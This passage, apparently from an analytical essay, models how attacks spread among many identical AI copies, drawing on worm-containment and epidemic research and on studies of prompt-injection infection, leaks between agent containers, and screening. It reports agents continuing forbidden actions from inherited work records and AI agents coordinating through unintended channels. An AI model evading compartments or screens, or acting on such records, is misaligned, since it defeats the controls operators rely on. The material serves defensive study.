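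Suppose each infected copy meets ten others, and an attack succeeds half the time against one template and never against another. R₀ is 5 if every copy runs the susceptible template and 0 if every copy runs the resistant one. In an even mixture, R₀ is 2.5, so the attack still spreads through the susceptible half. At least 80 percent of the copies would need the resistant template to prevent an outbreak, which is the usual immune fraction for an R₀ of 5.

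Using identical copies is an advantage if the operator has chosen or can make a template that resists attacks. The warning that protected Claude Haiku 4.5 was a single paragraph, and an operator could add it to the standing instructions of a million copies in one update. If the templates came from many companies, each company would have to add its own protection, and some might not.

Uniformity helps the attacker in the same way. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the researchers developed one form of attack for each model in 12 practice groups, then used it unchanged in 36 test groups with new users, memories, tasks and attacker's goals. The attacks still infected 38 to 98 percent of the assistants on average. This partly supports Bostrom and Shulman's argument about copy clans, since different memories and tasks did not stop one attack from working on many copies.

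A more resistant template makes such an attack more expensive to find. The search took 109 test runs and less than $2 of computing for GPT-OSS-120B, but 4,002 runs and about $199 for GPT-5.6 Luna. These amounts exclude the cost of the AI that conducted the search. The researchers stopped working on a stronger model, Grok 4.6, after 571 runs, when the attack reached a second assistant only about a fifth of the time. They expect a longer search would have succeeded, but did not test this. If one attack works on a million copies, even $199 comes to about 0.02 cents per copy.

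If an attack works on exactly one of two templates and the operator cannot tell in advance which, relying on a single template risks every copy. Splitting the copies evenly between the two limits the loss to half, unless the attacker finds a second message that works on the other template.

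## Building isolation into a population of copies

An operator can rarely be sure that a template will resist every attack, so it matters how far an attack can spread before someone stops it. Operators can cut connections once an outbreak begins, or they can divide the copies into compartments beforehand so that an attack seldom spreads from one to another. Cutting connections causes little disruption until an attack comes, but it works only if defenders react quickly.

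### How fast a quarantine has to be

Even the earliest filters against the Slammer worm came too late to limit its spread, according to *Slammer Worm Dissection*. The time available for a response depends on how quickly the attack doubles. An attack that starts with one copy in a well-mixed population of a million reaches 1 percent of it after about 13 doublings. That takes about 13 hours if the attack doubles every hour, but less than two minutes at Slammer's pace.

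Repairs are usually slow. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) note that it took 16 days before most machines were free of the flaw that the Code Red worm exploited. They therefore studied containment, which blocks an attack's traffic without repairing anything. Their simulated internet had 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tried ten addresses a second, about the same rate as Code Red.

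One response tested was blacklisting, in which every machine ignores all traffic from addresses that defenders have identified as infected. The other was content filtering, in which every machine recognises the worm and drops it, whichever machine sent it. To hold the worm to 1 percent of machines for a day, defenders had to blacklist each infected machine within 20 minutes, or start content filtering within two hours of the first infection.

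The limit is 20 minutes because an infected machine in the simulation needs about that long to find its first victim, so faster blacklisting brings R below 1. Content filtering allows more time because one sample of the worm is enough to block it everywhere. A worm that rewrites itself for each victim removes this advantage, since defenders need a new sample for every infected machine. Ideas that agents retell in their own words might be just as hard to filter.

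Defenders have less time to stop faster worms. At 100 tries a second, they could hold the worm to 10 percent of machines by blacklisting within 3 minutes or filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 tries a second, they had to start filtering within 2 minutes. Slammer had fewer targets than the simulated worm but searched faster. Its early growth matched that of a simulated worm making about 830 tries a second, so a response that took an hour was more than 20 times too slow.

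These results assume that every machine takes part. Moore and colleagues also simulated partial coverage on a map of the internet from July 2001, again with a Code Red-like worm and a two-hour reaction time. When three quarters of networks filtered traffic at their edges, the worm could still infect more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by just the 40 largest networks kept infections below 5 percent, because those networks carry most of the traffic between the others.

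Even the 100 largest networks, however, could not keep infections below 18 percent against a worm making 100 tries a second, no matter how fast they reacted. Moore and colleagues blame the 0.3 percent of paths between networks that stayed open. Their data put the open share of paths between individual vulnerable machines at 1.1 percent.

Unlike the defenders of the internet, an operator with a million copies in a few data centres could control every switch, so it would not have to persuade thousands of other organisations to install filters.

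A population of copies could also automate its response to an attack. In 2004 Chen and Heidemann reported a system that detects a spreading worm in about four seconds, less than half the Slammer worm's doubling time. By blocking the worm's traffic automatically, the system can protect more than 99 percent of machines from random-scanning worms. But the worm that Staniford and colleagues simulated, which started with a complete list of targets, infected 95 percent of a million machines in half a second, so only barriers already in place can help against an attack that fast.

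### Limiting contact with strangers

A limit on new contacts is one barrier to an attack's spread, and it works even if no one recognises the attack. Williamson (2002), in *Throttling Viruses*, observed that an infected machine contacts as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one mostly returns to those it has contacted recently. He proposed limiting how often a machine can connect to machines it hasn't contacted recently.

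Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a throttle that lets a computer connect freely to the five machines it has contacted most recently, but to only about one new machine per second. Other requests wait in a queue. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle treats the computer as infected with a worm and blocks all further connections.

The throttle stopped Nimda, a worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after one connection got out. It stopped Slammer in 0.02 seconds. It took more than five seconds to stop a slower test worm, which tried 20 connections a second and made five before it was stopped. In early tests on recordings of ordinary network traffic, most connections went through without delay, and the throttle never flagged legitimate use as a worm.

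The throttle was much less useful when only some machines had it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 computers, where it normally infected all of them in just over 20 minutes. Throttling a quarter or half of the computers did not slow the worm. With three quarters throttled, it reached only about half of the computers in the same time, and with all of them throttled it could not spread. The throttle restricts only what leaves a computer, so a throttled machine can still catch the worm from an unthrottled one.

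A copy with a few regular colleagues might hardly notice a limit on new contacts, but the limit would also protect it less. Throttling works well against random scanning because nearly every try fails. If the Slammer worm had made only one try per second to avoid detection, it would have doubled every 11 hours instead of every ten seconds. An attacker with a directory of identical copies could succeed at every try. At one new contact per second, the attack would double about every second and could reach a million copies in well under a minute. The operator would have to limit each copy to one new contact every 16 hours to slow the attack to one doubling every 11 hours.

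The throttle also wouldn't stop an attack that travels only between regular contacts. If the throttle ran on the same machine as the copy, an attacker who took over the machine could switch it off. A limit at the border of a compartment is harder to remove, and it applies to every copy inside.

### How many crossings a compartment can allow

Compartments have their own reproduction number, R\*, the average number of other compartments that one infected compartment infects. If R\* is below 1, an outbreak that infects every copy in one compartment will still die out before it spreads through the whole population.

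Colizza and Vespignani (2007), in *Epidemic modeling in metapopulation systems with heterogeneous coupling pattern*, derived this number for diseases that travellers carry between cities. If every patch has N members and k neighbouring patches, and R₀ within a patch is only slightly above 1, then

R\* = (R₀ − 1) × (pNα/μ) × (k − 1)/k.

p is the rate at which each member moves to another patch, α is the share of members who catch the infection during a local outbreak, and 1/μ is the average time they stay infectious. The middle factor, pNα/μ, is the number of infected travellers who leave the patch. R₀ − 1 is roughly the chance that one of them starts a new outbreak. The last factor excludes the patch the infection came from.

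Equations that treat the infection as a continuous quantity would not show this threshold, for the same reason they fail for rare long jumps.

The formula is simpler for copies if every copy in an infected compartment catches the attack at once and stays infected until defenders clean the whole compartment. Let n be the number of copies in the compartment, T the time until the clean-up, and c the rate at which each infected copy makes successful crossings. A crossing is successful if it starts an outbreak in a clean compartment. Then

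R\* = ncT.

With a million copies per compartment and a clean-up after one hour, R\* stays below 1 only if each copy averages fewer than one successful crossing per million hours, or about 114 years. With 100 copies per compartment and the same clean-up time, the limit is one per 100 hours. The table shows the shortest average time between each copy's successful crossings that keeps R\* at or below 1.

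| Time until clean-up | 100 copies per compartment | 10,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 100 hours | 14 months | 114 years |
| 1 minute | 100 minutes | 7 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 second | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

A compartment of any size can make no more than one successful crossing on average before the clean-up, so the limit per copy is lower in a larger compartment.

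An operator would want R\* well below 1, because an outbreak that starts in one compartment infects 1/(1 − R\*) compartments on average, including the first. That is two compartments when R\* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. Compartment size also matters, since ten compartments hold a thousand copies if each holds 100, but ten million if each holds a million.

Even when R\* is above 1, compartments can slow an attack. In a population of 10,000 compartments, if each infected compartment infects two others in the hour before it is cleaned up, the attack takes up to about 13 hours to reach them all. Without compartments, the same attack might take seconds.

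Some of the table's assumptions are pessimistic. Copies take time to infect one another, so many would be infected for less than the full hour. Some crossings would also reach compartments that the attack had already infected.

Other assumptions are too optimistic. Infected copies may contact strangers far more often than healthy ones do, so an operator has to estimate c from what the network would allow rather than from normal traffic. The time until clean-up also has to be counted from infection rather than discovery. If an attack went unnoticed for nine months, as happened to SolarWinds' customers, then to contain it, even in a compartment of only 100 copies, each copy could make no more than one successful crossing every 75 years.

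Defenders who work at machine speed can greatly loosen the limits. Cutting the clean-up time from an hour to a second allows 3,600 times as many crossings. This requires automatic detection and resets, and every false alarm would interrupt or erase the work of a whole compartment.

If the copies and their defenders both speed up a thousandfold, c rises by a factor of a thousand and T falls by the same factor, so R\* does not change. If only the copies speed up and human defenders still need an hour, R\* becomes a thousand times as high.

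Hubs also raise R\*. *Invasion threshold in heterogeneous metapopulation networks* (2008) finds that uneven connections help an epidemic spread from patch to patch. Suppose 99 of every 100 compartments each exchange messages with ten others, and the remaining one with 500. In Colizza and Vespignani's model, where better-connected patches also have more members, R\* is then about 12 times as high as in an even network with the same average traffic. A directory, a shared file store or a monitoring service that every compartment uses could become a hub.

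In the airport network, even very little travel can let a disease spread worldwide. Colizza and Vespignani consider a very mild influenza, with an R₀ of 1.1 and an infectious period of three days. To spread worldwide, it would need about 20 travellers a day between neighbouring cities in an evenly connected network, but only about one a year on the quietest routes of the real airport network. Those routes carry about one traveller every hundred days, which is above the threshold. Studies of pandemic planning similarly found that travel restrictions would not slow global spread much unless they were more than 90 percent effective.

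### Compartments that leak

An operator can count only the connections it knows about. In September 2026, researchers at Tencent's Zhuque Lab looked for unintended connections in 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing AI agents, as part of *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*. Agents in such tests usually work on separate tasks and have no reason to communicate.

One of the set-ups, mini-SWE-agent, runs each coding agent in its own container, a software environment with its own files, but the containers joined the same default network. The researchers used only the tools an agent would have to start a small file server in one container and read three newly created markers from it in another. They gave the second container the server's address, so the test showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it. Turning off the second container's network closed the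 path.

In one set-up, Harbor, each session ran on a separate network, and the same kind of transfer failed. Other set-ups had possible connections that did not depend on a shared network. Some tests of web-browsing agents used shared accounts and applications, where one agent could leave text for another to read later, even if the two never ran at the same time. An operator could check for such paths by placing a marker in one compartment and searching for it in the others during and after the run.

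*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently coordinated through an unintended message board. It also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories. Copies with internet access may therefore be able to coordinate through ordinary websites, even if the operator has cut every direct link between them.

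A leak matters more if the copies readily act on what comes through it. The Tencent researchers tested this with 20 scenarios in areas such as medical privacy, refunds and software releases. In each one, an agent could inspect a case and then take either a forbidden action or a safe one. The agent received an ordinary task, a direct harmful request, or an unfinished record of work in which another model had inspected the case and was about to take the forbidden action. When the agent received the record, its only new instruction was to continue. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the agent took the forbidden action.

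| Model | Ordinary task | Direct harmful request | Unfinished harmful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

Harmful actions rose from 0–5 percent on ordinary tasks to 40–95 percent after exposure to an unfinished record of harmful work. Qwen obeyed most direct requests for such work anyway, so the record added little. The other three models were much more likely to continue harmful work than to start it when asked. An operator who tests agents only on ordinary tasks, or only with direct requests, could therefore overestimate how well they would resist an attack from another compartment.

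The results do not provide an infection rate for the compartment formula, partly because no agent had to pass the attack on. The researchers ran each scenario once per condition, and finding no harm in 20 ordinary tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent. They also inserted the harmful record as the agent's own earlier work, which probably gave it more authority than a message from a stranger would have had.

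### What isolation costs

Barriers against attacks can also get in the way of work. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured a related tradeoff in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven AI agents. They sent one agent a message designed to make the group mix explosive chemicals. They then tried to make the agents more suspicious, either with safety instructions or with "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious message safely.

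With no defence, 76.7 percent of the simulations ended without an explosion. The most effective defence, an active vaccine, raised this to 90 percent. With this vaccine, the agent remembered refusing a malicious message and warning its colleagues.

Peigné and colleagues tested whether the defences made agents less cooperative by giving them harmless but unusual instructions and counting how often they complied. They report that the defences tended to reduce cooperation, and that in some models the safer agents were more suspicious and therefore less cooperative.

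The experiment used OpenAI models from 2024 and earlier, and it measured agents' willingness to follow single requests, not how well a team completes a job. It also tested suspicion rather than separation into closed compartments, which would stop a colleague's message from reaching an agent at all. A suspicious agent still receives the message and can decide that it is genuine.

How much separation slows the work would depend on how well the compartments fit it. If 100 copies run a hospital's records and rarely need anyone outside the group, isolating them slows their work very little. If a project needs a thousand copies that constantly exchange results, and the operator divides them into ten compartments, most of their messages would have to cross between compartments. The operator would then have to accept slower work or larger compartments.

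Isolation can also keep out help, as it does for Åland's remote plants. The active vaccine worked partly because agents warned one another, and complete isolation would stop those warnings. Limits on contact that slow an attack also slow warnings sent by the same route, and the attack starts first.

A separate channel for warnings and repairs would avoid much of this delay, but it should run only one way. If copies can receive messages on the channel but not send them, an infected copy cannot use it to infect others, so it adds nothing to R\*. The channel is still a common source, since an attacker who controlled it could reach every compartment. That is a reason to release even repairs in short stages. Copies would also need another way to report attacks, and whoever reads those reports could become a hub.

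### Separation, rate limits and screening

Of these barriers, only full separation can reduce c to zero, and only if it has no leaks. It suits copies with no need to communicate, such as those that each serve one customer. It also suits a reserve of clean copies that could help restore the rest. Elsewhere it may not last, because people and copies who need to work together have a reason to get around it.

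Rate limits let copies cooperate and can slow even an attack that nobody has seen before. But c depends on how many crossings succeed, and a limit reduces only the number of attempts. If half of all messages from an infected copy would start an outbreak, and clean-up happens after one hour, an effective limit would allow each copy in a compartment of 100 only one message across the border every 50 hours, which few teams could work with.

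Screening makes each message less likely to spread an attack, so copies can send more messages without raising the risk. If a screen let through one attack in 10,000, and every attack that got through started an outbreak, each of those 100 copies could send a message every 36 seconds. No published test comes close to showing that a screen is that reliable. The classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught all 104 infected memories in one test, but a classifier that misses almost 3 percent of attacks would still have a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. At a miss rate of 3 percent, each copy could send one message every three hours.

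A screen could also edit messages, as well as accept or reject them. In a follow-up test by the Tencent researchers, agents received only part of the harmful record. DeepSeek-V4-Flash never took the forbidden action, though it often stalled instead of doing something safe. GLM-5.3-Flash took it in 6 of 60 trials, always when the partial record included a complete action waiting to run. The test was exploratory, but it suggests that a screen could pass on findings, remove pending actions, and require the receiving copy to get new permission for anything consequential.

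Copies of one template share blind spots, so a different model should probably screen their messages. Anderson recommends the same for monitors, ideally with a model from a different family. Even then, an attacker who obtained a copy of the screening model could practise on it until a message got through.

For that reason, an operator would do better to combine screening with a rate limit and fast clean-up. If each compartment held 100 copies, clean-up came after one minute and the screen missed 3 percent of attacks, each copy could send one message across the border every six minutes with R\* at 0.5. That rate is fast enough for much human office work, but very slow for minds that think a thousand times faster. If an attacker found a message that always passed the screen, R\* would rise to about 17, and the operator would have to close the borders until somebody repaired the screen.
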